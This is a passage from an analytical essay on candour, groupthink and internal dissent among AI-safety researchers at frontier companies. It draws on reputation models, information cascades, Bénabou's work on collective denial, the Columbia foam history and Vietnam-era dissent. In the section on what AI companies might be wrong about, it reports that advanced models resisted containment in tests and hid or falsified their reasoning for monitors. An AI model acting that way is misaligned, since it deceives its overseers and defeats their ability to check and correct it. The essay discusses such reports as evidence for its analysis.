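
Asch's line-judging experiments show that some people will contradict their own eyes to avoid standing out among strangers, but they don't measure how often safety researchers contradict their own analysis. An expert may trust her judgement more than Asch's students trusted theirs, but she also has a salary and friendships to lose. More importantly, nobody can see the chance of an AI catastrophe as they can see the length of a line. If nine able colleagues think the danger is small, their opinion is evidence,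 and a tenth who moves towards their view may be reasoning well. Asch's accomplices were also lying on instruction, whereas most of the people Carla misreads have said nothing.

### Honest advisers who fear looking biased

Even someone who cares only about getting decisions right can have a reason to hold back. In the previous section's models, the speaker slanted his report because he wanted something different from the listener or because his boss judged him by how closely it matched her own guess. Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) removes both motives. Its honest adviser wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, and she worries about her reputation only because she wants him to believe her next time.

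Suppose a safety engineer advises a manager on two launches, one after the other. Each is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and her tests are right three times out of four. The manager thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she is honest and a 20 per cent chance that she is an alarmist, who would warn him whatever the tests showed. She is in fact honest. She warns him about the first launch, and it turns out that she was right. Bayes' rule gives his new opinion of her as

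$$P(\text{honest} \mid \text{correct warning}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.75}{0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 1} = 75\%.$$

Her reputation has fallen from 80 to 75 per cent, even though she was right, because an alarmist would certainly have given the same warning. A mistaken warning would have lowered it to 50 per cent. Saying that the launch was safe would have raised it to 100 per cent, even if the launch had then gone badly, because alarmists never call a launch safe.

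Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough compared with the present one, the manager learns nothing from the adviser's first report. The manager can't rely even on a reassurance, because he knows that honest advisers hold back warnings to protect their reputations. But by Morris's formulas, the engineer in the example above does best to report honestly unless the second launch matters more than about 34 times as much as the first. Morris observes that concern for reputation distorts advice mainly when the present decision is unimportant. This is reassuring for most engineers, but an AI researcher who expects the decision about superintelligence to matter far more than any before it could easily put the ratio above 34.

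The result also depends on everyone knowing which way a biased adviser would lean. If the manager suspects that the engineer might be either an alarmist or a company loyalist, and she can choose among warnings of several strengths, Morris expects advisers to favour the moderate ones. Officials in Washington kept hearing of "immense potential but also immense risks", which is the sort of message this would produce. But if the engineer could later prove what her tests had shown, concern for her reputation would encourage her to tell the truth.

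Managers can't just stop judging their advisers, because the fear of a bad reputation also restrains real alarmists and helps to expose them. Blunt speech doesn't prove that the speaker is honest, either. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, showed that under some conditions an unbiased expert will deliberately take an offensive position to protect her reputation. In a community that admires bluntness about AI risk, a researcher could gain standing by sounding more alarmed than she is.

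### Three kinds of cascade

Suppose a hundred employees who had said nothing about a system's safety sign a memo calling it unsafe. Their managers can't tell from the signatures alone whether all hundred had been worried all along, because at least three different processes could have produced the memo.

In a preference cascade, people reveal a view they already held, each made bolder by those who spoke before. Granovetter described a similar process in riots, where each person becomes more willing to join as others do. Kuran used preference cascades to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

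In an information cascade, people copy others' choices because those choices look like better evidence than their own. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this works in 1992. Suppose a hundred employees each test a system separately, then decide in turn whether to sign a warning that it is unsafe. Each test is right two times in three. The first two employees get "unsafe" results and sign. The third gets a "safe" result, but she sensibly signs too, because their two results outweigh her one. Everyone after her is in the same position and signs regardless of their own result. The hundred signatures then contain no more evidence than the first two, and if the system is actually safe, there was a one in nine chance that both of those tests would be wrong.

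In an availability cascade, a term from Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, people hear a claim so often that it comes to seem likely, and they repeat it to others. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests this as one explanation for the enormous audience that Coxon's resignation drew, since more senior people had already said much the same. He points out that a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. According to Willison's (2026) summary, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill responded to Coxon by recalling that as a young man he had caused unjustified panic among peers who knew less about technology than he did.

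Only a preference cascade shows what people believed all along, and even then the last people to join may not have shared the belief. Once ninety colleagues have signed a warning, refusing may be more awkward than signing. Someone who thinks the system is safe may then sign to avoid explaining himself, which is preference falsification in the opposite direction.

To tell the processes apart, the managers would need to know what people thought before anyone spoke. Old memos or an anonymous poll from the previous year would help. Some evidence of this kind exists for AI. The AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers dates from 2022, when people talked about extinction in public much less often. Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump* reported that Hubinger had written "it would be better if nobody was building AGI" a year before he backed Coxon in September 2026, so he at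 least was not copying Coxon.

### Fear and frankness at AI companies

Richard Ngo has given one of the more detailed accounts of keeping quiet at an AI company. He worked on OpenAI's governance team, forecasting what advanced AI could do and what risks it would bring, according to the podcast Manifold, which interviewed him. In the thread under the 2025 post by Ishual and Bagiński, he recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while he was at OpenAI, and a milder version at DeepMind. Looking back, he often couldn't identify anything specific that had been worth fearing. Even when he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, he was scared of making people angry enough to fire him.

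Ngo came to think that "PR risk", the danger that a remark will embarrass an organisation, works largely through herd behaviour. In his view, few people ask whether a statement would do harm, and almost everyone watches what everyone else is watching. If so, an insider who keeps quiet to protect her influence also adds to the impression that the subject is off limits. But Ngo didn't test his fear by speaking out at the time, so he can't be sure it was groundless. Nanda thought some of the caution was justified.

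Ngo's main example was the shift in Washington after ChatGPT, which he thought had swept away the results of quiet influence. Another participant attributed the shift to ChatGPT itself rather than to a few brave speakers, a possibility Habryka had also acknowledged. The participant added that even if the open letters of 2023 did change minds, they may have done so by telling officials that many experts were worried. In that case, the officials were responding to new information, not revealing a doubt they had been hiding.

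The thread gives a small sample of what staff would say when asked directly. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone "seems really bad", and that he wished people could coordinate not to. Another participant supported a global ban or pause and called the current way of developing AI insane. He wrote that he had said so in many conversations but didn't think he had ever written it publicly. His comment is the thread's best evidence of a preference cascade. Gao's is weaker evidence because he had been saying the same thing loudly for some time.

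Nanda also thought that Gao's statement committed him to less than his admirers supposed, though Nanda knew that Gao's real views were stronger. Someone could agree that racing ahead without solving alignment would be bad, yet expect researchers to solve it in time or think that in practice companies should keep racing. Many people approved of the statement, but they did not necessarily want a ban. The staff letter of July 2026 has a similar limitation as evidence of hidden dissent, since Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive among its signatories.

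Some of the replies count against the idea that fear keeps staff quiet. The Anthropic employee who favoured a worldwide halt said that he regularly voiced such views inside the company and hadn't suffered particularly for it, though he doubted that this was true elsewhere. Something closer to one of Granovetter's thresholds held him back. He worked on making models more capable, and thought he would probably quit if he believed that large fractions of the staff at other companies felt as he did, but he didn't believe that. Transformer quoted the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek as saying that people there complain all the time that AGI doesn't exist yet.

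Buteau, who writes as Ishual, condensed his conversations with uneasy friends at AI companies into a single dialogue. In it, the friend refuses to say publicly that an international agreement would be better than the race, because he would lose face with colleagues and might even lose his job. Buteau replies that the hostility may be imagined and that many of those colleagues might agree with the friend. This is a diagnosis of pluralistic ignorance, and neither man knows whether it is correct. The friend could find out fairly easily by asking a few colleagues in private.

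People outside the companies have similar worries about funders. Habryka has argued that Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety work, avoided grantees who might say strange or controversial things, giving them less money without telling them why. He called this partly speculation, and he thought his own organisation was among those it would no longer fund. A second critic, who was more tolerant of political caution, said the funder had discouraged or blocked some attempts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers, apparently because it considered the messengers too inexperienced. Someone else doubted that it had blacklisted anyone and thought it had few staff for technical grants and few good projects to support. If Habryka is even partly right, an unwritten rule could silence more people than a written one, because grantees have to guess what they can say and nobody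 corrects those who guess too cautiously.

Advocates of candour want to reverse the pressure, which is also dangerous. Ishual and Bagiński asked their community to praise company researchers who speak out against the race, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who don't. One reader took this as a threat. Another predicted that once such a norm existed, people would push researchers into statements more extreme than their beliefs. Bagiński and Buteau's side answered that they had never wanted anyone to endorse a view they didn't hold, and a sympathetic commenter thought the field was far from such pressure.

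The worry is still reasonable, because the post is a call for people to denounce the race. If a community honours only those who do so, an optimist has the same kind of reason to misrepresent his opinion as a worried researcher at a company where everyone seems calm. He would have no such reason if the community expected researchers to state their views, whatever those were.

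## How an organisation comes to believe its own reassurances

The employees in the last section knew what they thought and kept it to themselves. C4, the next step in the argument for candour, is the claim that an organisation which hears only mild doubts comes to believe that only mild doubts are warranted, and that some of the doubters come to believe this too. This needs explaining, because hiding a doubt doesn't obviously make it go away. An engineer can tell her boss every week that a launch is fine while still thinking it isn't.

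Organisations can also grow more confident without anyone deceiving themselves. If the most worried staff leave, those who remain are more optimistic on average, though none of them has changed their mind. Newcomers who have heard only the reassurances may believe them in good faith. Self-deception requires that people who saw the bad news forget it or stop believing it because they don't like it.

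### When denial is contagious

The economist Roland Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, worked out when sensible people would do this together. The members of a joint project all see the same news about it, good or bad, so nobody is copying a better-informed colleague as in an information cascade. Each then chooses whether to carry on working, at a cost *c*, or to stop. Her eventual payoff is

$$U_i = \theta\,[\alpha e_i + (1-\alpha)\,\bar e_{-i}].$$

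Here *e* is 1 if a person carries on and 0 if she stops, and the barred term is the average of *e* among her colleagues. The project's value, *θ*, is high after good news (*θ*<sub>H</sub>) and low after bad (*θ*<sub>L</sub>). A share 1 − *α* of her outcome depends on her colleagues.

While they wait for the outcome, members also feel hope or dread, worth *s* points for every point they expect to gain or lose. A member who gets bad news can face it, or she can suppress it by explaining it away or not thinking about it. Suppressing it spares her the dread, but she then goes on working when she should have stopped. It also reassures her less if she knows she does it habitually, because she can't treat her cheerful memories as evidence and falls back on *q*, the chance, before any news arrived, that it would be good.

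Suppose Dora is one of ten engineers who share everything equally, so that *α* is 0.1. If the project is sound and all ten carry on, each gains 10 points. If it is flawed and all ten carry on, each loses 10. Good news had an 80 per cent chance, carrying on costs 0.5 points, and *s* is 0.12. The news is bad. Dora's total, counting her feelings as well as the outcome, is:

| | Dora faces the news | Dora suppresses it |
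|---|---|---|
| Her nine colleagues face it | 0 | −0.30 |
| Her nine colleagues suppress it | −10.08 | −9.78 |

When Dora's colleagues face the news, they stop, and she loses nothing if she stops too. If she alone suppressed it, she would gain 1.2 points from hope but lose 0.5 through effort and 1 through her own harmful work. When her colleagues suppress the news, she loses 9 points whatever she does. If she faces it, she loses another 1.08 points to dread. If she suppresses it too, she instead loses another 1.5 through effort and damage, but she now believes there is an 80 per cent chance that all is well, which gives her 0.72 points of hope.

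So Dora does best to face the news if the others do and to suppress it if they suppress it. Either habit can last, although one costs everybody nearly ten points and the other costs nothing. Bénabou proved that there is a range of *s* for which both can last if

$$(1-q)(\theta_H-\theta_L) < (1-\alpha)(-\theta_L).$$

The left-hand side is the comfort a member gives up because a habitual denier can't fully trust her own good cheer. The right-hand side is the damage that colleagues in denial do to her, which she can stop thinking about by joining them. In Dora's team the two sides are 4 and 9, and both habits can last for any *s* between 0.10 and 0.15.

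The condition fails if carrying on does some good even after bad news, because *θ*<sub>L</sub> is then positive. A footballer whose team-mates refuse to believe they are losing has less to dread, so he finds it easier to look at the scoreboard. Bénabou calls this useful optimism group morale. Under his general rule, the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle, other people's denial makes a person's own denial more tempting when theirs harms him and less tempting when it helps him.

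In Bénabou's model, denial spreads mostly down a hierarchy. A worker may lose his job because his manager ignored a warning, while the manager loses little if the worker is too optimistic, so the worker has more reason to adopt the manager's outlook than the manager has to adopt his. Bénabou expected the problem to be worst in ventures that combine new and complex technology, a profitable upside and a small chance of disaster, and among people who can't easily escape the consequences. A frontier AI company fits that description uncomfortably well. But he acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied this sort of motivated thinking across a whole firm, and he relied on case studies and experiments with individuals.

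Bénabou's title takes the word "groupthink" from the psychologist Irving Janis, who in 1972 blamed it for the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. Janis listed symptoms such as an illusion of unanimity and pressure on dissenters, and thought close-knit groups were most at risk. Later writers disputed his account of those episodes, and laboratory experiments have given the theory only weak support, since close-knit groups haven't reliably made worse decisions. In Bénabou's version, the members only need to suffer from each other's mistakes, whether or not they like each other.

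### Foam on the space shuttle

People can also lose a doubt without wanting to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger decision, called one way this happens the normalisation of deviance. People see something the design doesn't allow for, nothing terrible follows, and they gradually come to see it as normal.

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off a ramp on the external fuel tank, near the struts that held the shuttle's nose, and broken a hole in the left wing. On re-entry, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing from the inside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), traced how NASA had got used to losing foam from that part of the tank.

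The first known loss of foam from the ramp was in 1983. NASA classed it as an in-flight anomaly, which meant that somebody had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Engineers repaired the shuttle's damaged tiles and managers closed the case, but the paperwork didn't mention correcting the cause of the foam loss. In 1992 the ramp lost foam again, on a flight that returned with the largest patch of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed that case by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", and another by deciding that losing foam was "not considered a flight or safety issue". Accepting a risk at least means admitting that it exists, but the Board found that over the years NASA's staff blurred the distinction between these two claims.

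In October 2002, foam from the ramp gouged a booster during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis. The specialists who examined the launch film recommended the usual classification, but this time managers rejected it. They asked the tank project to find the cause and report by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to fly on 10 November. They then let the deadline slip until after Columbia's flight as well.

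Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, argued for flying at a review on 31 October. He said that foam had never endangered a shuttle in 112 flights, that experienced people had applied it and, incorrectly, that the ramp's design hadn't changed. He also said the chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than on previous flights. The Board remarked that he could as accurately have said it was just as high. NASA's safety office put the chance that the foam would stay on at 99 per cent, although the ramp had shed foam on about one flight in ten.

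The 112 safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because NASA knew of only four on which the ramp had lost foam. Even if each of those losses had a one in ten chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of all four crews returning safely would have been about two in three.

The day after Columbia's launch, the film specialists saw that a large piece of foam had hit the left wing, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked a manager to look into getting military images of the wing in orbit. This was the first of three requests, according to the Board's account of the flight, which Spaceflight Now republished. NASA's managers ultimately declined to ask for any images. By the afternoon of Page's request, before anyone had analysed the impact, senior managers had already decided the strike was of little concern.

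Engineers at Boeing worked through the weekend anyway. They used a program called Crater, which predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. They discounted this, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in earlier tests, but the debris in those tests was about 400 times smaller. A similar program, based on tests with ice, indicated that anything hitting the wing's front edge at more than 15 degrees would go through it. On one possible path, the foam would have hit at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that foam is lighter than ice and judged that the edge would hold. They never fully explained these assumptions to the managers.

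On 21 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, told a meeting that the foam strike made no difference to the current mission "because there is not much we can do about it". She was more interested in whether the reasoning for flying after October's foam loss had been sound. If it hadn't been, NASA would have to delay the next launch, which she was due to help manage, and a high-priority stage of work on the space station would be delayed too. Managers came to treat the damage as something to repair after the landing.

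Vaughan's explanation accounts for why the strike looked familiar. It accounts less well for why, in October, NASA dropped a classification it had always used before, just when using it would have delayed the station. A wish not to know seems to have contributed to that decision. Ham's remark also resembles a case in Bénabou's model where members have already committed themselves and bad news can only take away their hope. But she may simply have believed what she said, although nobody could know that nothing could be done without knowing how bad the damage was.

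The Board endorsed Vaughan's diagnosis in *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter that compares Columbia with Challenger. But Vaughan wrote most of that chapter herself, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, so the endorsement is not quite independent confirmation.

### How to recognise self-deception

People frightened by a risk can easily mistake a manager's calm about it for self-deception. The manager might instead be lying, might honestly disagree, or might know the odds and be gambling.

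People's own investments can help to show whether they are lying. Cheng and colleagues, whose 2012 study Bénabou cites, looked at the mid-level managers who turned mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. These managers were more likely than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries to buy a house at the peak of the market, and they were slower to sell when prices fell. People who secretly expected a crash would have been unlikely to do that. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns likewise held 30 per cent of its shares until the last day. Both groups seem to have believed in what they were selling, but their investments can't show whether they had deceived themselves or just made a mistake.

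Bénabou describes two sets of experiments on how people treat welcome and unwelcome evidence. Participants learned over several rounds how they ranked in intelligence. They adjusted their opinion of themselves too little after bad news, and came closer to the right adjustment after good news. Some even paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank didn't reflect on anyone. That control matters because careful people rightly check a surprising result harder than an expected one, and this becomes self-deception only when they do it because they dislike the result.

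NASA's record looks bad by this standard. The engineers had a reason to distrust Crater's alarming result, and they used that reason to discount it. The safety office's reassuring figure of 99 per cent would have failed the same scrutiny, because it left out three known foam losses and averaged in a second ramp that had never shed any foam. But different people handled the two figures, so the bias may have been more in which results the organisation accepted than in any one person's thinking.

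A third sign is that people loosen a limit as the evidence approaches it. Someone who knowingly takes a risk can say beforehand what would make her stop. NASA's rule about anomalies set such a limit, but when the foam came off again, managers stopped calling it an anomaly. People also loosen limits for good reasons, so it matters whether they learned something reassuring first. NASA's managers had not; they were still waiting for the tank project to tell them why the foam had come off.

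### What AI companies might be wrong about

Most leaders of frontier AI companies don't appear to have suppressed the bad news. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that researchers had found these models difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

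Their leaders have said related things in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development was the most important thing the company had published in a while. Hubinger wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the pace of progress.

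NASA's managers told each other that the foam was no threat, whereas Altman and Amodei publicly warn of grave danger and keep building, which looks much more like a gamble taken knowingly. A warning alone proves little, of course, and can also advertise how powerful a company's product is. But Anthropic also told Mills that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. If OpenAI keeps to them, it will have tightened its limits, while NASA loosened its own.

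But several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so her sources probably overstate the gap between staff and executives. But any such gap doesn't fit Bénabou's hierarchy, in which staff take their beliefs from their leaders. The executives may be in denial while their staff are not, or both may see the same risk and disagree about whether it is worth taking.

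We can't settle this by looking at private bets, as we could for the mortgage managers. Nobody can collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone, so fearing that outcome gives a researcher no financial reason to sell her shares. Whether she keeps or sells them is some evidence of how well she expects the company to do if people survive, but almost no evidence of whether she expects them to survive.

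The companies are more likely to deceive themselves about whether their own participation helps. They argue that somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do, and that if the careful companies withdrew, careless ones would lead and safety researchers would lose access to the models they most need to study. They conclude that it is safer for a careful company to stay at the front, even if that means building something it fears.

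An AI company may be right that it is safer to build the technology itself than to leave it to less careful competitors. But ambitious people would also like this to be true, because it turns well-paid and fascinating work into a duty. Several companies can believe it about one another at once, and they can't all be right. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they worried about what Google would do with advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they worried about OpenAI. Each time, people who feared a race added a competitor to it. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argued that activists who fear AI have only ever accelerated it. That is probably too sweeping, because nobody knows how fast Google would have gone alone. The same uncertainty is a reason to doubt confident claims that Anthropic's existence has made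 things safer.

An employee could test her belief in the argument by checking whether her company examines how much it speeds up its rivals as closely as it examines its contributions to safety. She could write down what would persuade her that the company was doing more harm than good, and reread it in a year. If she can't think of anything, her belief probably doesn't rest on evidence. She could also ask people who know the field as well as she does but own no shares in the company, which is roughly how Cheng and colleagues used the lawyers.

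She may not want to know. If the rivals will carry on regardless, learning that her own company makes things worse would add to her dread but give her little power to prevent the outcome. She would be in the same position as Dora was when all nine of Dora's colleagues had suppressed the news.

### Alarm can be motivated too

Worried people also have incentives to believe what they do. The writer who accused the AI field in 2019 of exaggerating how soon human-level AI would arrive thought the exaggeration was mostly unconscious. Optimists about a project attract more money than pessimists. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, and the project received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union. Fear also attracts money. In the 1980s, some American computer scientists played up a Japanese AI programme to get more support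 from their own government, as their colleagues later admitted privately. The Japanese programme then fell far short of its goals.

The writer was especially suspicious of an organisation that expected human-level AI within about 20 years but considered many of its reasons too dangerous to publish. Outsiders could not check this claim, which also justified racing to build the technology first, much as the companies' argument about careless rivals does now.

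Critics replied that the same method could be used to accuse anybody of bias. One thought that somebody could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards predicting that AI will arrive late, in which case neither essay should change anyone's mind. Another pointed out that AI researchers who remembered earlier collapses in funding were afraid of hype and considered distant predictions more respectable. A third observed that universities and think tanks benefit from any technology that brings great opportunities and great risks, because people then need their guidance. The accuser answered that one can argue for anything, but some cases are stronger than others. That is fair, but the post didn't measure the pressures on each side. Surveying researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying, as one critic suggested, would have been a better start.

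Later events weakened the accusation. By November 2026 an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. One participant in the 2019 discussion admitted six years later that they had badly underestimated AI's practical impact, and thought the boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their motives. Finding a motive for a belief is a reason to give the believer's word less weight, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false. This applies equally to a company's reassurances and its critics' alarm.

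Bénabou briefly considers groups that are too pessimistic. If people dislike disappointment more than they enjoy hope, they may suppress good news rather than bad, and his results extend to this collective "defensive pessimism". He thought this was less common than suppressing bad news, but it might be more common than he thought in a community that honours people for being worried.

### Whether a warning corrects a group or hardens it

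C4 matters to someone considering a public warning because a group that has deceived itself may not listen. Bénabou calls this "the curse of Cassandra", after the Trojan prophet whom nobody believed. If members have already sunk their effort into the project, a warning can't recover it and only spoils their hopes, so they may ignore the warning or punish whoever brought it. If they can still change course, they may all be better off listening, but only if they do so together. Dora's team can still change course, but anyone who faces the news alone ends up slightly worse off than before. With the numbers above, denial is Dora's better choice until at least four of her nine colleagues face the news.

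That is a reason to warn many people at once, so that they can see others taking the warning seriously. Speaking privately to one manager after another may fail each time, even if each of them would have listened in a group. But the exact number is specific to the example, and real colleagues can't see as easily who has faced what.

A more frightening warning could help or backfire. If the news is bad enough, mistakes can become so harmful that people give up their denial, but their colleagues' denial also becomes more frightening. Bénabou found that when members' fates are closely tied, or when they began with great confidence in the project, worse news can push a realistic group into denial.

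NASA's history offers a little evidence about real groups. The Challenger inquiry was about as forceful as outside criticism gets. In December 1988, less than three years after that accident, debris badly damaged Atlantis's tiles during launch, and by the second day of the flight Mission Control had asked the crew to inspect them with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. In 2003 Columbia carried no arm, and managers turned down images that might have served instead. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also blamed safety staff who had stopped speaking up about foam. Outside criticism may have made NASA more careful for a time, with the effect fading as safe flights accumulated, but this is a guess from only two episodes.

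The 2019 quarrel shows both effects on a small scale. The accusation used words like "scam", and one reader said such language made him more guarded against the accuser. Others thought the post overreached but were glad of it because it let them consider possibilities they had been treating as closed. One participant suggested that secret reasons would be easier to trust if someone both sides respected examined them and reported how serious they were. An AI company employee who can't publish what she has seen could ask such a person to examine it, without having to call anyone a fraud.

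Bénabou recommends that organisations set up protection for whistleblowers and appoint devil's advocates before there is any bad news to suppress. A group already in denial won't vote to protect the person who is about to disturb it, but the same people might have agreed to do so earlier. Members who expect bad news to resurface whatever they do also have less to gain from suppressing it.

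## What objecting from inside can achieve

Thiokol's engineers very nearly stopped the Challenger launch by objecting over the telephone, and NASA went ahead only after Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. A public warning could hardly have stopped the launch, because the engineers learned about the cold the day before, too late for any newspaper to print their fears by morning.

That evening shows why quiet objection can be the better route. The engineers saw the danger before anyone outside could have, and they were talking to people who could delay the launch. They could also suggest a fix, waiting for a warmer day. Insiders at AI companies have similar opportunities. Nanda has described the people an insider can try to influence: those who build the models and might use safer techniques, the security staff, those who decide which policies the company will support, and the senior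 managers who make the highest-stakes decisions. An outsider can write to the senior managers too, but she will rarely know that a choice between two training methods is coming up, let alone which is safer.

### Internal reports at ordinary companies

The first step in the argument for quiet objection (Q1) is that trusted insiders can make an organisation safer. Some measurable support comes from data on the hotlines and web forms through which staff at large companies report misconduct to management, often anonymously. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained data on more than 900 of these systems at US public companies. *Whistleblower Hotlines* (Pelletier, 2019) puts the number of reports they analysed at nearly two million.

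*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an early version of the two professors' study. Staff used the systems much more at some companies than at others. A company where use was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much companies typically differ) had 3.9 per cent fewer lawsuits pending the following year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9 per cent fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4 per cent less.

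Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits, which suggests that the reports do not merely reflect trouble. Stubben and Welch concluded that they help managers deal with problems early. But the companies that used their reporting systems most also tended to be older and more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance tended to use theirs less. A well-run company may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue it, in which case a badly run company might gain little by adding a hotline. Fewer lawsuits also do not prove that anyone is safer, because a manager who hears about a hazard early can use the time to prepare a legal defence instead of removing the hazard.

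Some whistleblowing hotlines barely work. Eugene Soltes reported in 2020 that one person who answered a company's hotline didn't know it was for whistleblowing.

The reports in the study covered matters such as theft, harassment, accounting and workplace safety. Almost everyone agrees that theft is wrong, and managers can stop it without changing what the company is for. A researcher who asks her company not to build its next model is asking for much more, and she can't use the figures on lawsuits to predict whether anyone will listen.

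### How managers rate people who challenge them

An employee who objects internally has to make her case under her own name. In 2012, Ethan Burris studied how this affects an employee's standing. He distinguished challenging voice, which aims to change an accepted policy or practice, from supportive voice, which defends one. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* describes his three studies.

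Burris's first study used data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors. People who challenged existing practice got worse performance ratings, and people who supported it got better ones. This might only mean that poor performers complain more, or that people in badly run restaurants have more to complain about. In the second study, Burris therefore had 45 business students and professionals play the manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported a policy. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. The third study put 204 undergraduates into teams of four to plan supplies for a chain of bookshops. Few of the people in these studies had much at stake, but the findings were consistent across all three. UT Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers*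 (2009), which drew on an earlier version of the work, says that employees who fear repercussions aren't being paranoid.

NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes two later studies that found an exception: a survey of 143 managers in China and 266 of their staff, and an experiment in which 528 American adults imagined leading a company. In both, leaders saw people who raised concerns as a threat and so gave them less authority. Leaders did not feel threatened when the same person also helped them a great deal, for instance by taking on work when the leader had too much. So an employee may be able to earn a hearing for unwelcome views by being helpful, as advocates of quiet objection say.

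Employees who have earned their managers' trust may not use it to raise concerns. Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* describes experiments with 214 employees and 55 leaders, in which employees on good terms with their supervisors were less likely to speak up about risks. Managers took such concerns better from people of higher rank to whom they weren't close. The experiments used written scenarios, so the result is only suggestive, but it raises the possibility for Q1 that becoming trusted may also make a person reluctant to say anything that would put the trust at risk.

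### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson saw this happen in the American government while working on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as the United States slid into the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) tried to explain why the many officials who doubted the war had done so little to prevent it.

Part of his answer was what he called the effectiveness trap. Officials' most valuable possession was their "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections, and the worst thing colleagues could whisper about them was that they were losing it. They therefore stayed silent, or gave way on the current issue, to keep their influence over later ones. They also decided against resigning in protest because they might prevent a few bad things by staying. Even rich and famous officials with secure reputations kept quiet rather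 than lose their connection with power.

Insiders who save their influence for a more important decision may keep postponing their objection. Suppose Erin, a safety researcher, believes that a forceful objection has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding and will use up all her influence either way. Winning today's argument would remove 1 point of risk, and winning next year's would remove 3. She can expect to remove 0.2 points by speaking today or 0.6 by waiting and then speaking, so she waits. But next year a still larger decision will be approaching, and the same reasoning will favour waiting again. If there is only a one in four chance that she will speak next year, she can expect to remove only 0.15 points by waiting, which is less than she would by speaking today. Waiting is better only if that chance is above one in three.

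The trap is therefore worst where the stakes keep rising, as many AI researchers expect them to, because there is always a more dangerous model ahead to save one's influence for. Erin could protect herself by deciding now which future event would make her speak up, and telling a friend. She should also question whether objecting uses up influence. Someone who objects rarely, is right, and has been a good colleague may gain influence by objecting.

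Thomson also described how the government made its doubters comfortable. His White House superior used to call him his "favorite dove", and he admitted that this gave him a considerable sense of dignity. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". When George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, began to express doubts about Vietnam, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to make his case at each new stage of the war. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, and his colleagues could feel that they had given the case against the war a full hearing, but the escalation continued.

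Once everyone knows that a man will object, they learn nothing when he does. If Ball would have opposed any escalation, however sensible, then by Bayes' rule Johnson had no reason to change his estimate when Ball opposed this one. Johnson would have had to follow Ball's reasoning, and people who have heard the same reasoning several times are unlikely to follow it again. Softening had little to do with this failure, because listeners discount a dissenter whose role is accepted, however blunt he is.

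The government also used its doubters to soothe outside critics. Officials thought they were the best people for the job, so a White House colleague of Thomson's who had doubts about the war spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations for it, answering letters and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and housewives. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark at the end of the title.

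This is one man's memoir, written after he had decided that the war was a disaster, and it can't show that louder dissent would have worked better. He granted that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left before the autumn of 1966. But Ball's years of patient argument are about as good a test of Q1 as one could find, because he had rank, access and the respect of his colleagues, and he still couldn't stop the war from growing.

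### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

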